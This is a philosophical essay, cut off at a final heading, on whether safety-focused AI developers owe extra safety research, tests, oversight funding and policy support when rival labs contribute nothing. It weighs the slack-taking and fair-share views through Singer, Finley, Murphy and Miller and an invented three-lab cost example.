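# Whether safety-focused AI developers must supply the safety goods their rivals neglect

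## The question and the goods at stake

A small number of companies build the world's most capable AI systems, and they differ widely in what they do for safety beyond their own products. Some publish research on how models fail, give away the tests they use, pay outsiders to check their work and argue for laws that would bind them, while others do little of this. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's comparison of nine such companies, lists 46 works on extreme risks published by Anthropic and none by xAI or Mistral.

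The question is whether a developer that worries about these risks, and has funded its share of the common work, owes more when it sees a rival funding none. The rival has left work undone, and people may be harmed as a result. But the careful developer did not create that gap, and filling it would leave less money for competing with the rival.

In its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Companies write such passages partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the wording is weak evidence of how likely the harm is. It does show that Anthropic thinks investors should know about the possibility.

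### Four kinds of safety good

In this report, a safety good is anything a developer can supply that reduces AI risk for people beyond its own customers. There are roughly four kinds.

Published research is the most familiar of these goods. It includes interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), methods for supervising models that outperform their supervisors, and studies of dangerous abilities. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a 2025 paper on insuring frontier AI, attributes the shortage of such research to the fact that whoever does it bears the costs early, while the benefits spill over to everyone else. Research helps outsiders only if a lab releases it. The forum post *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that a lab may hold a finding back because it could also make rivals' models more capable, or because the lab may gain more reputation by waiting until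 the public cares more about safety. Other labs can also ignore what is published. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom*, another forum post ("p doom" is the probability of catastrophe), argues that without regulation, cautious labs will adopt new safety methods and slow down while reckless labs ignore them and pull ahead. That argument depends heavily on the premise that caution slows a lab down.

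A second kind of good is shared tests and tools, such as software for monitoring AI agents or a set of questions for testing whether a model would help someone build a weapon. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues observe in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) that developers can share such tools widely without making them less valuable. But unlike clean air, the tools need people to build and maintain them.

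Labs can also fund outside oversight, either by external evaluators, which are organisations that test a developer's models or review its safety practices, or by public bodies that do similar work. This provides a check that people can trust without taking the developer's word for it. Paying to build up an evaluator that can examine any company's models benefits everyone, whereas paying for a single review of a lab's own model mostly benefits that lab.

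The last kind is political support for rules. A lab can testify to legislators, answer consultations or back a bill, and a sound rule protects people regardless of which companies supported it. Unusually, this good, if achieved, binds even the companies that contributed nothing. It is also hard to supply. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) argues that measures that constrain companies meet resistance unless the companies see the rules as fair, technically justified and applied consistently to their competitors.

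The idea of dividing safety up this way is about a decade old. AI Impacts (2016) broke the development of "friendly AI" into components and argued that they might be different types of public goods.

### What a lab owes on its own models

A lab's safeguards on its own models are a separate matter. Before release, a lab can test a model for dangerous abilities, train it to refuse certain requests and protect the model's files from theft. After release, the lab can watch for misuse. It owes these safeguards because the model is its own, and a rival's carelessness does not excuse it from providing them.

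The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own as they approached danger thresholds, and that some of them now cite conditions that depend on competitors.

Much of what governments have asked of labs also belongs in this category. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the voluntary commitments that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord deals with internal controls, audits and board oversight. A company could keep such promises without publishing a paper or releasing a test.

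A lab's own duties sometimes overlap with the supply of safety goods. A lab that invents a monitoring method for its own model meets a duty of its own, and it also supplies a safety good if it publishes the method. Even safety work that a lab doesn't share can benefit others. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several firms compete to sell products built on it. The provider may invest too little in safety because other parties keep part of the value its safety work creates.

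Slowing AI development requires a lab to restrain its own conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes this kind of restraint, as when a factory limits its pollution, from giving up resources for a common project. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in 2026 asking Washington to back an international framework for slowing development, and said that competitive pressure prevents any one lab from slowing alone. Their argument applies only partly to safety goods, because a published test works whether or not rivals publish theirs, while a lab that slows alone may lose its place to rivals that carry on.

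### Public goods and free riders

Economists call something a public good if it is non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can keep out people who have not paid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the example of Bob, who pays for a streetlight and cannot stop his neighbour Sally from benefiting. Scientific ideas are usually public goods too.

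Some safety goods fit the definition of a public good better than others. Published research fits it well. A test that five companies share under contract is what economists call a club good, because one member's use leaves no less for the others but the members can exclude everyone else. A lab can often choose which kind of good a result becomes by publishing it, licensing it or keeping it secret.

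Blomquist and colleagues point out that the computing power, research funding and specialised talent that go into safety goods are both rival and excludable. An engineer who spends a year on a public test suite cannot spend that year on the company's next product. The supplier alone gives up these resources, while everyone benefits, including its competitors, so a market will tend to produce too few safety goods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that companies have less reason to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many harms from AI fall on third parties. For example, a person depicted in a fake intimate image may never have been a customer of the company whose model produced it.

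These conditions invite free riding, which means enjoying a shared good while contributing less than one's share. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the incentive arises when a member's benefit depends mainly on what the others give, the member gives up more by contributing than it gets back, and its choice has little effect on what the others do. If every member reasons this way and nobody contributes, the good is never produced. The group then has a free rider problem even though nobody is free riding, because there is no good to enjoy.

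### Three labs and sixty units

An agent's fair share of a common burden is the part it would carry if everyone who ought to contribute did so. Suppose three labs, A, B and C, are equal in size, wealth and the risk they create, and together should supply 60 units of safety goods. Each lab's fair share is then 20 units. Real labs are not equal, so their fair shares are much harder to work out.

If C supplies nothing, the result is what philosophers call partial compliance, in which some of those who ought to contribute do so and others do not. The 20 units C fails to supply are the slack. A and B can then give less than 20 each, give 20 each and leave a gap of 20, or give 30 each and close the gap. Giving 30 is slack-taking, which means doing more than one's fair share to cover what others have left undone.

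Some invented prices show the incentives at work. Let each unit cost its supplier $1 million and save each of the three labs $400,000, through fewer accidents and less public distrust, for instance. A unit is then worth $1.2 million to the three together, more than it costs, but only $400,000 to the lab that pays for it. If all three supply 20 units, each receives $24 million in benefits for $20 million and comes out $4 million ahead. If C supplies nothing, the results depend on A and B:

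| A and B each supply | Total supplied | Units missing | Net result for A and for B | Net result for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | $0 | $0 |
| 10 | 20 | 40 | −$2 million | +$8 million |
| 20 | 40 | 20 | −$4 million | +$16 million |
| 30 | 60 | 0 | −$6 million | +$24 million |

C does better by abstaining whatever A and B do, and the more they give, the more C gains. A and B would each save money by stopping too, so narrow self-interest cannot explain why they should give even 20. The reason must be the effect on people outside the three labs, who bear much of the risk but do not appear in the table.

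The table also assumes that every unit does some good on its own. That is plausible for research, where 40 units of work might deliver two-thirds of the value of 60. Other goods provide no value until they are complete. If a working inspection body requires 60 units, then 40 may achieve nothing, and A and B waste their money by stopping at 20 each.

Once C has defaulted, somebody has to bear the loss. Caney (2016) explains the logic in *The Struggle for Climate Justice in a Non-Ideal World*. A theory of justice sets each agent's duty so that, if everyone complies, people receive the protection they are entitled to and nobody carries more than a just share of the burden. When some agents default, either the people who need protection get less of it or the remaining agents do more. Caney gives the example of a colleague who fails to mark her share of the exam scripts. Perhaps I should mark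 hers as well as my own; if nobody does, the students don't get their results.

Whether C acts wrongly is a further question. C's use of a published test takes nothing away from A or B, so the usual complaint against free riders is that they unfairly claim a privilege while relying on others not to claim it. C might reply that it never asked for the good. The philosopher Robert Nozick illustrated that reply with a gang that throws books into people's houses and then demands payment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a counterexample from Nozick's critics, in which a village is threatened by tigers. A fence protects everyone or no one, and each villager gains far more from it than they give up by helping to build it, so a villager who refuses to gather wood is unreasonable. AI safety work resembles the fence if the risks are real, and some developers doubt that they are. The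 Future of Life Institute reports that Mistral's leadership consistently downplays the risks of the most advanced systems and at times dismisses them. A and B face much the same practical problem whatever C's motive, since 20 units are still missing.

### Who counts as safety-focused

In the example, A and B are willing by stipulation. Outside it, "safety-focused" is often a lab's own description, which critics dispute. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the company has always devoted a substantial fraction of its efforts to studying AI risks, addressing them and informing the public, and has also advocated regulation. The essay commits Anthropic, without waiting for rivals, to embedded evaluators, who are external but have continuing, employee-like access inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's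 share filing as playing down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and as showing that Anthropic will not slow its development unless the rest of the industry does.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers ranked Anthropic first of nine and gave it a C+. They graded against fixed standards, not on a curve, so a lab can lead its rivals and still fall well short. Likewise, if lab A gave 12 units, lab B gave 5 and lab C gave none, A would look careful by comparison, but it would still owe 8 units of its own share before the question of covering for the others arose.

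### Four answers

There are four main views about what a lab should do once it has supplied its 20. The slack-taking view holds that willing agents must cover what others leave undone, at least while the burden stays bearable, so A and B owe 30 each. The fair-share view holds that nobody's duty grows because someone else defaults, so A and B owe 20 each and anything more is generosity. The crowding-out view holds that when A and B cover for C, they make it easier for C to keep giving nothing and for others to give less. The race-to-the-top view holds that a careful lab's good practice pushes rivals, through hiring, customers and publicity, to match it.

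Slack-taking and fair shares are rival accounts of what A and B owe. Someone who holds either account could accept either prediction about what C will do, crowding out or the race to the top.

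## The view that willing agents must take up the slack

People who hold the slack-taking view consider the person in danger first, and only then how the helpers should divide the work. If someone will drown unless I help, and the sacrifice is bearable, I ought to help, whatever the reason nobody else is helping.

### Singer's pond

The standard example comes from Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). Someone walking past a shallow pond sees a child drowning in it. They ought to wade in, because muddy clothes are trivial next to a death. Singer draws the general principle that if we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything morally significant, we ought to do it. He also accepts a stronger version, which requires us to keep preventing such things until we would have to give up something comparably important.

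Singer wrote the essay in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and civil war had made refugees of at least nine million people from East Bengal. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, but donors had given about £65 million in total. Most of those who could help were doing little or nothing. Singer asks the reader to imagine that other people around the pond, no further away than the reader, have noticed the child and are doing nothing. He thinks it would be absurd to conclude that the reader is now less obliged to pull the child out.

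A donor might still object that famine relief is different. If everyone in my position gave £5, the fund would have enough, and I have no reason to give more than the others, so I need give only £5. Singer accepts both premises but points out that the first is conditional, so it follows only that I would owe £5 if everyone gave. Not everyone gives, so a sixth pound from me still relieves suffering that nobody else is going to relieve.

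If everybody gave as much as they could, the fund would receive more than it could use, and some of the sacrifice would be wasted. Singer argues that this can only happen when donors give at the same time without knowing what the others will do. Someone who gives later, or who can predict what others will give, owes no more than the amount still missing. Labs could oversupply safety goods in the same way. If A and B each assume that the other will stop at 20 units, and each adds the 20 that C failed to supply, they produce 80 units when 60 would be enough. A duty to take up slack therefore works much better when labs disclose what they are funding.

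### Two children and two adults

In Singer's pond case, any one bystander can save the child. Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, describes a variant that raises the problem of each person's share of a rescue. Two children are drowning, and each of the two adults present could easily save one. One adult does nothing. The other could save both children, but only just.

Each adult's fair share is to rescue one child. The philosopher Liam Murphy holds that the willing adult has done enough after the first rescue, and David Miller holds that justice does not demand a second rescue, though common humanity may. Most people react differently. According to Bajaj's *The weight of fairness* (2019), refusing to take up the slack would in many such cases show callous disregard for people in dire need.

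That reaction carries some weight, but the willing adult also seems to have a legitimate complaint about doing two people's work, and it is not obvious how a duty can bind someone if it is unfair to them.

### An unfair duty that still binds

In 2014, the philosopher Anja Karnein offered a solution centred on the distinction between what a rescuer owes the victim and what the rescuers owe each other. *Filling Collective Duty Gaps*, a paper about harms that a group causes although no member did serious wrong, builds on this distinction.

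The adult who stays at the pond has one relationship to the children and another to the adult who does nothing, and the two involve different duties. By doing nothing, the second adult breaks a duty to the children and also leaves the first with extra work, which gives her good reason to resent him. But the second child had no part in what went wrong between the adults. She is still drowning, the first adult can still reach her, and nothing has cancelled what the first adult owes her. So the first adult must go back into the water, even though the other adult has treated her unfairly.

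Opponents say that this moves responsibility from the person who defaulted to the person who complied. Karnein denies this, arguing that the idle adult remains fully to blame for not carrying out the rescue he should have, and that the willing adult has her own duty because a child is in danger and she can help.

More familiar defences of slack-taking count the unfairness to the rescuer as a reason against the duty to rescue, but one that the child's life outweighs. On those accounts, enough unfairness could release the rescuer. Finley reports that the philosopher Keith Horton takes a view of this kind, on which the complaint gets stronger the more slack a person must take up, and counts against the duty past a certain level of sacrifice. Karnein instead treats the unfairness as a complaint against the defaulter that doesn't count against the duty, and Finley is inclined to agree. *Filling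 Collective Duty Gaps* takes a position between the two. It adopts Karnein's distinction but still considers the severity of the unfairness alongside the severity of the harm and the burden of putting it right.

This disagreement would matter if B joined C in supplying nothing. A would have to go from 20 units to 60 to fill the whole gap, which would leave it $36 million behind at the invented price of $1 million a unit. Horton could say that the large cost to A and A's serious complaint together defeat the duty, while on Karnein's account presumably only the cost could defeat it.

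### Dire need

Zofia Stemplowska, another philosopher, defended a narrower duty in 2016, which applies when taking up the slack is necessary to help people in dire need. She argued that we aren't excused from a burden merely because someone else's wrongdoing created it. Hardly anyone disputes that a child orphaned by a murder has as strong a claim to help as a child orphaned by an earthquake, even though the murderer created the need for help by breaking a duty. *Filling Collective Duty Gaps* gives the same reply to the objection that slackers could raise morality's demands on everyone else. If we rejected every duty that arises in this way, we would owe nothing to people whom others had oppressed or exploited.

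Stemplowska argues that when someone is in dire need and I can help, the only good excuse for not helping is that the burden is unreasonably heavy. Unfairness concerns how my burden compares with other people's, and it doesn't make mine any heavier. Saving the second child takes the same effort whether the other adult refused to help or was never there. So if I would have had to save both children on my own, I still have to save both when the other adult refuses.

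Stemplowska gives a further argument, against the idea that each person's share is fixed. In the example, ten children are drowning and ten adults are present, so each adult's share is one child. One adult then saves all ten with no noticeable effort. If shares were fixed, the other nine adults would each still have a duty to rescue a child, which makes no sense because no children are left to rescue. Stemplowska concludes that a duty depends on what remains to be done. I think this is the weakest of the three arguments, because an opponent could accept that people owe less when others do more than their share, but deny that they owe more when others do less.

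Stemplowska doubts that there is a duty to take up slack in Caney's example of marking exams, though she asserts this without arguing for it. If she is right and the duty is restricted to dire need, C's missing 20 units create a duty for A and B only if people's lives or basic safety depend on them.

Defenders and opponents of this view can reach similar conclusions in practice. *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue* denies that justice requires anyone to take up slack, but grants that those who have done their share will often have a humanitarian duty to do more. Others generally may not enforce that duty, and the victims cannot say that a person who neglects it has wronged them. Owen (2018), writing about states that refuse to take in refugees, reads Miller's view as allowing the victims a secondary complaint against a state that did its share but could have taken more without unreasonable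 burden, though their main complaint is against the states that refused. Owen himself holds that all the states share a duty to remedy the injustice the refugees suffer, and that this duty requires the others to do more when some refuse their part and nobody can effectively coerce them. Stemplowska goes further and holds that the duty to take up slack is always enforceable. In the case of AI, that would allow a government to make A pay for more than its share if people had no other protection, whereas on the humanitarian view the government could usually only ask A to do so.

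### Burden dumping

Critics often call the principle behind slack-taking unfair because it makes conscientious people do other people's work. Finley agrees there is unfairness but blames the people who left the work undone, whom he calls burden dumpers. The idle adult at the pond, for example, wrongs the child he had a duty to save, even if somebody else saves her. He also wrongs the other adult, who has to do more than her fair share because of him.

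Finley uses a harder case to work out who wrongs whom. Three children are drowning, and I could save two as easily as the other adult could save one. I save none. By tremendous exertion the other adult saves two, and the third child dies. Only I have wronged that child, since the other adult did everything she could. But if she had stopped after saving one, we would both have wronged both of the remaining children. The duty to take up the slack is therefore real, and she can fail in it, but it never replaces the duty of the person who defaulted.

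I can't excuse myself by saying that I expected her to manage. Finley points out that "expect" can mean either "predict" or "demand". I may have correctly predicted that she would save them all, but others were still entitled to demand two rescues of me. Finley takes no position on the psychological question of whether people contribute less when they know that someone will cover for them.

When several agents default at once, each has a cleverer excuse available. Suppose each of our three labs can supply at most 30 units. B and C supply nothing, and A supplies its maximum. B can now say to A: "C was never going to help. If I had joined in, you and I would have supplied 30 each to reach 60. You would have supplied 30 either way, so I have put no burden on you." C can say the same about B. Finley considers a version of this argument with six children to save and three swimmers, each of whom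 can save two easily and three at most.

Finley's answer draws on Alvin Goldman's account of voting. A vote for the winner helps bring about the victory even if the winner would have won without it. Similarly, each refusal pushes towards an unfair division of the work, even if no single refusal settles the outcome. To show that this is enough for blame, Finley imagines that someone has been poisoned and that two people each hold one ingredient of the antidote, useless without the other. If one refuses while the other pleads with him to help, only the first is responsible for the death. If neither is willing, both are responsible, although neither could have saved the victim alone. B did not show the willingness that a decent person would show in that position.

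Blame also requires a fair opportunity to do better. On the theory of responsibility Finley adopts, people must be able to recognise what they ought to do and to act on it, and coercion can excuse them. Finley thinks most people meet these conditions when it comes to rescue, because the need is easy to understand and information about it is easy to find. It is less clear that AI developers meet them. If C has reasonable doubts about the danger, given the evidence, A may have no complaint against C, though A may still owe people protection.

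### What the slack-taker can claim back

Finley suggests that the unfairness should affect what compensation the defaulters owe. *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*, which takes the other side of the debate, accepts a similar claim. If a lifeguard insists on finishing his beer and sandwich while a swimmer struggles, and a bystander goes in instead, the bystander can demand that the lifeguard cover whatever the rescue cost.

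When labs A and B cover for lab C, each ends up $6 million behind instead of $4 million ahead, so C's default costs each of them $10 million. C ends up $24 million ahead instead of $4 million, and its extra $20 million equals the other two's combined loss. If C paid each of them $10 million, all three would be back where full compliance would have left them.

A would need a contract, a court or a regulator to collect on its moral claim to $10 million. Finley's more practical suggestion is to use the complaint to apply pressure. His example is US climate policy. People outside the United States often suffer most from its failures, but US citizens can do most to change it, and they can complain that their government has dumped burdens on them. Customers or legislators might similarly listen to a lab that has paid for a rival's share when they would not listen to the people at risk.

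The claim for compensation does not entitle A to wait for its money before acting, because the second child needs help before the adults can settle who owes what.

### The limits defenders accept

Few defenders think a willing agent must always take up all the slack. Finley holds that what each rescuer owes depends on the rescuer's abilities, the extent of the need, the total burden others can reasonably ask the rescuer to bear, and the part of the need that others can be expected to meet.

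The main limit on this duty is how much sacrifice it can require, and defenders disagree about where that limit lies. Under Singer's stronger principle, people must give until a further gift would hurt them as much as it helped the recipients. *Filling Collective Duty Gaps* sets a less demanding limit, using the example of the Air New Zealand jet that crashed into Mount Erebus in 1979, killing 257 people. An inquiry blamed the airline's incompetent procedures. On this view, the airline's present-day staff need not become destitute to compensate the victims' families, but they could fairly be made to go without a pay rise. Finley deliberately leaves the amount open. His argument supports the claim that A and B owe more than 20 units and that C wrongs them by leaving the extra to them, but it doesn't establish that they owe 30.

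Agents also have no duty to make an effort that cannot succeed. *Bridging The Emissions Gap* (Schwenkenbecher 2013), which argues for slack-taking in climate policy, gives the example of three people facing a wardrobe that takes four to lift. They have no duty to try lifting it, though if someone is trapped underneath, they must look for another way to help. This matters for safety goods that are worthless until complete, such as the inspection body that needs all 60 units. If B drops out and A can afford only 30, A should spend its money elsewhere, such as on research, where every unit helps.

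Urgency affects how long a willing agent may spend trying to get the defaulter to act. If a swimmer is going under, a bystander has time to shout at the lifeguard only once. If the harm is years away, A and B can first press C to act, and they have less reason to take up the slack immediately.

The duty may also leave agents some choice about how to meet it. Finley discusses Mare Nostrum, Italy's search-and-rescue programme in the Mediterranean, which by his account rescued some 200,000 people in the year it operated. Italy asked the rest of the European Union to help with the cost. Suppose that France is helping nobody and Italy complains. If France then joins an equally good rescue effort run by Bulgaria, Italy's burden stays the same, but Finley holds that Italy no longer has a complaint against France. Likewise, C could answer A's complaint by funding good safety work of its own choosing,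 even if A would have preferred something else.

### Whether AI risk fits the argument

If A and B do owe 30 units each, they can save money by cooperating. When both raise their work from 20 units to 30, each loses only another $2 million, because each also benefits from the other's extra work. If B stays at 20 and A covers the whole gap alone, A ends up $16 million behind. Whether this applies to real developers depends on several facts about AI risk.

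The danger has to be serious, and the missing work has to reduce it. Both conditions certainly hold at the pond, but with AI they are matters of probability, and the conclusion depends heavily on the probabilities. Suppose the 20 missing units cost $20 million and would lower the chance of a disaster that kills a million people by one in 100,000. That saves ten lives on average, at $2 million each. If the reduction is only one in ten million, the same money saves a tenth of a life on average, and A and B could almost certainly do more good with it elsewhere. These figures are invented, and real ones would be very hard to estimate.

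The duty must also extend to strangers. Nobody can identify the particular people a published test will protect, and most of them live far from the lab. Singer's principle applies regardless of distance, but *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue* holds that in normal cases the duty arises only when rescuer and victim are physically close. Anyone who accepts that account needs a further argument to extend the duty from saving a child in a pond to AI safety.

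The work must also be of a kind that one lab can do for another. Finley notes that voting fails this condition, because I should not vote twice if my neighbour stays at home. C's safeguards on its own models fail it too, since A cannot refuse dangerous requests on behalf of C's model or guard C's files. Research and shared tools meet it, because a monitoring method protects people equally well whichever lab publishes it. Political support meets it only in part, since A can pay for more lobbying but cannot supply C's endorsement of a bill.

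*Filling Collective Duty Gaps* also challenges the idea of shares. An airline can have a duty and divide it among its staff because it has a procedure for making decisions. The paper argues that groups such as "polluters" or "the affluent" have no such procedure, so they cannot act as a group or have a group duty to divide. AI developers look more like polluters than like an airline. If the argument is right, A cannot complain that C left part of a joint task undone, but it also cannot defend itself by saying it has already done its own part. The only remaining question is how much A can bear for the sake of something this valuable. By contrast, *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue* argues that bystanders on a beach hold the duty jointly from the start and must first coordinate to divide it fairly.

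A lab that builds powerful models may not be a bystander, in which case it could owe more than a rescuer does. Even if it is one, it may lose more than money by helping, since the invented prices leave out the effect on A's market position. If paying for C's share let C overtake A, and C's carelessness then made a disaster more likely, A's spending could leave people in more danger than before. The slack-taking view would not require A to spend the money in that case, since the duty exists to protect those people.

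## The view that no one owes more than a fair share

People who hold the fair-share view accept that 20 units are missing and that C should have supplied them, but they deny that C's failure obliges A and B to supply more. On this view, a lab that supplies more than its share may deserve praise, but one that supplies only its share has met every duty that others can hold it to.

### Cohen on who lets people die

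The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave an early version of the argument in 1981, in reply to Singer. According to Pomona College's *Shared Responsibility* (2021), a teaching guide to Cohen's paper, he agreed that we have a duty not to let people die, and that affluent people could prevent deaths by giving until they were nearly poor. But he denied that everyone who stops short of that point lets somebody die. He argued that if I have given my share and you have given nothing, only you let the remaining victims die.

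Cohen gave the example of a ship's engineer who lets the helmsman steer. If the helmsman lets the ship go off course, it doesn't follow that the engineer let it go off course. Cohen thought that, in the same way, if I leave you to do your part of a rescue and you let people die, I have not let them die.

This is not enough to establish Cohen's conclusion. C's failure does not become A's merely because A left C to do its own work, but A may have a separate chance to prevent the harm. If the engineer sees rocks ahead, knows that the helmsman is asleep and can easily reach the wheel, but does nothing, the engineer does seem to let the ship hit the rocks. A lab that knows about the missing 20 units and could supply some of them is in much the same position.

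Cohen also worried about incentives. If everyone accepted a duty to cover for others, a person tempted to hold back could expect that "those with tenderer consciences than himself would make good the deficiency" (quoted in Finley). Cohen's remaining argument is that it is unfair to hold people responsible for more than their share. DiGiovanni (2012), in *Against Collective Consequentialism*, explains that Cohen defended fairness itself by its results, claiming that a public moral code with fair shares does more good than one without. His case therefore depends on how people behave, and much of it would fail if they gave just as much when they knew that others would cover for them.

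Cohen conceded that if one of two bystanders runs away from two drowning children, the one who stays should do somewhat more than a fair share. He rejected only an open-ended commitment to do more. Pomona College's guide raises the question of whether anyone who concedes this much can stop short of Singer's position. Fairness alone can't set the limit, because it was already unfair that the bystander had to save the second child. Cohen also needs a limit on how much a person must sacrifice, and many defenders of slack-taking accept one too.

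### Murphy's compliance condition

Liam Murphy developed the view most fully. In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), he argues that the common complaint that utilitarianism demands too much does little more than affirm the status quo. Any moral theory can demand a great deal of someone unlucky. DiGiovanni reports two of his examples. A parent with a chronically ill child and no health insurance may have to take whatever job pays most, and someone ordered to cooperate with a murderous regime may have to flee or die. Murphy instead objects that when some people don't comply with a principle like Singer's, it demands more of those who do.

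His compliance condition rules this out. It applies to principles that give everyone the same moral aims, and it has two parts:

- The principle should not demand more of an agent as the agent's expectation that others will comply falls.
- What it demands of an agent when only some people comply should not exceed what it would demand, with everything else about her situation unchanged, "under full compliance from now on".

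Murphy then proposes the collective principle of beneficence, which meets the condition. It requires everyone to do as much good as they can, up to a limit on sacrifice. According to Schwenkenbecher, an agent reaches that limit when its expected well-being is no higher than it would be if everyone complied.

Kugelberg and Stemplowska, in *Partial Compliance Theory*, explain that Murphy sees the duty to help as belonging to the whole group of people who are able to help. He limits what each member owes to a fair portion of that duty, so if one member neglects their portion, the others' portions do not grow. But each person individually has a duty not to harm people, so Murphy's limit gives a lab no excuse for releasing a dangerous model of its own.

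Because the view sets fair shares by assuming full compliance only "from now on", a lab can owe part of what others neglected in the past. Suppose C supplied nothing last year, and the 20 units it left undone still need doing on top of this year's 60. If all three labs complied from now on, they would share 80 units, so A would owe about 27. A's share would include some of the work C neglected last year, but none of what C is neglecting this year.

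Kugelberg and Stemplowska object that any moment for fixing the shares is arbitrary, for example when one adult reaches a pond of drowning children twenty seconds after another. They suggest dividing the work again each time somebody defaults. If ten adults could save ten children and five of the adults leave, the five who remain would owe two rescues each. Murphy would reject this because it brings back the duty to take up slack.

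### The condition applied to three labs

DiGiovanni breaks Murphy's principle into three steps, which fit the example of the labs:

1. Imagine that everyone complies. A, B and C each supply 20 units.
2. Work out how well off A would be in that case.
3. Return to the real situation, in which C supplies nothing, and find what A can do that helps people most without leaving A worse off than in step 2.

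If we count only what A spends, A owes 20 units, because it would spend $20 million under full compliance and so must spend up to $20 million now. It would still owe 20 units if B also dropped out, although 40 of the 60 units would then be missing.

Murphy's limit, however, concerns how well off A is overall, and in the example every unit saves each lab $400,000. Under full compliance A comes out $4 million ahead, which sets the limit. Suppose that C gives nothing and B gives 20 units. A then gains $8 million before supplying any units itself, and each unit it supplies reduces that gain by $600,000 after its own savings. A's gain falls to $4 million after about 7 units, and A may stop there. If B reasons in the same way and also stops at about 7, A gains less than $3 million from B's work. That is already below the limit, so A owes nothing, and then B owes nothing either.

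The duty breaks down because C's default hurts A and B as well as the public, and Murphy's limit counts that loss as part of their sacrifice. A defender could avoid the problem by counting only what each lab spends on the common work. Cohen's version also avoids it, because he divides up duties rather than sacrifices. The usual statement of the fair-share view, that A and B owe 20 units each, holds only if the view is read in one of these two ways.

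A may also have to supply more than 20 units under a limit on sacrifice. DiGiovanni points out that Murphy can say the rescuer must save a second child if doing so would leave her no worse off than she would be under full compliance. Likewise, if A has built a test for its own use and can publish it without any sacrifice, A cannot cite the limit as a reason to keep it private, even if A has already supplied its 20 units.

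More awkwardly, each agent's share depends on how many agents ought to contribute, whether or not they do. Suppose there is a fourth lab, D, of the same size, and the total needed is still 60 units. Each lab's share falls from 20 units to 15. If D contributes nothing, like C, then A and B together owe 30 units instead of 40, and the public loses 10 units of protection because there is another free rider.

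### Miller's argument about responsibility

David Miller reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. In *Taking up the slack?* (2013), he considers agents who can prevent some harm by acting together and who each know their fair share, but some of whom choose to shirk. His examples include countries that have agreed quotas to stop overfishing. He asks what justice requires of those who have already done their share.

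Miller's answer depends on who is responsible for the missing work. A person who walks away from a pond can be responsible for what they fail to do, unlike a tree that falls across the path to it. As Kugelberg and Stemplowska present the argument, we recognise defaulters as moral agents by holding them, and not the people who complied, responsible for their failures. C therefore keeps the primary responsibility for the missing 20 units. In another of Miller's examples, Bert steals Anne's money. Justice does not require Charles to put this right, although he very likely should return the money if he happens to be able to.

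Miller allows that A may have a humanitarian obligation to help fill the gap, and Schwenkenbecher reports that Miller says the same about states that have made their share of emission cuts. But he thinks others may not force A to do more than its share.

Kugelberg and Stemplowska reply that we can hold wrongdoers fully responsible and still have a duty to help their victims, as with the child orphaned by a murder. Miller could answer that hardly anyone disputes the duty to help orphans, while A's duty to the public is in dispute. Even so, it would be strange if people had a weaker claim on A because C had wronged them. Karnein's distinction between what a rescuer owes the victim and what the rescuers owe each other is also a reply to Miller, since it leaves C just as responsible.

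Miller's argument is more convincing about enforcement. If a government could make either A or C pay for the missing units, it should make C pay. That does not settle what the government may do when it cannot compel C, perhaps because C operates in another country. In that case, somebody will go without protection unless A does more, even if C is clearly responsible for the shortfall.

### Two complaints of unfairness

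A could complain that covering for C leaves it worse off than C, which has contributed nothing. It could instead complain that it has to take on a burden that was C's. Schwenkenbecher, following Miller and the philosophers Sabine Hohl and Dominic Roser, argues that the first complaint is implausible because the same reasoning would also support unacceptable conclusions.

At the invented prices, A trails C by $1 million for every unit A supplies, because all the labs enjoy the same benefits and only the suppliers pay. If A and B supply 30 units each, A finishes $30 million behind C, and if they supply 20 each, A finishes $20 million behind. The gap closes only when A supplies nothing. If trailing C excused A from its twenty-first unit, it would also excuse A from its first, so nobody who thinks that A owes 20 units can rely on this complaint.

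The complaint about bearing C's cost has the right baseline. If everyone had complied, A would have paid for 20 units, so only the units beyond those 20 are an extra burden.

Murphy himself denies that a duty to take up slack is unfair in the standard sense, because it applies to everyone equally, including C. Horton (2011), in *Fairness and Fair Shares*, answers with the example of Jake, a prisoner who agrees to do a month of extra work for extra rations. At the end of the month, the warden demands a second month's work before handing them over, and defends himself by saying that he treats every prisoner this way. Jake still has a good complaint, because the warden has broken an agreement, and breaking everyone's agreement is no fairer than breaking one. Similarly, Horton argues, fairness requires that everyone who should contribute to a common task share its burdens, and a principle that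 makes the willing do more violates this even if it applies to everybody. This seems right, and it supports the fair-share view better than Murphy's own explanation does.

But the people at risk can make the same kind of complaint. *Fair shares and others responsibilities* (2008), a philosophy blog post, points out that they shouldn't have to suffer for other people's moral failings either, and that they would suffer far more than the helpers. When A and B stop at 20 units, the burden of C's default falls on the public, who did nothing wrong and are much less able to bear it than an AI company is. So the complaint that someone else's failure created the burden can't, by itself, show that A should be spared rather than the public.

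### Emergencies

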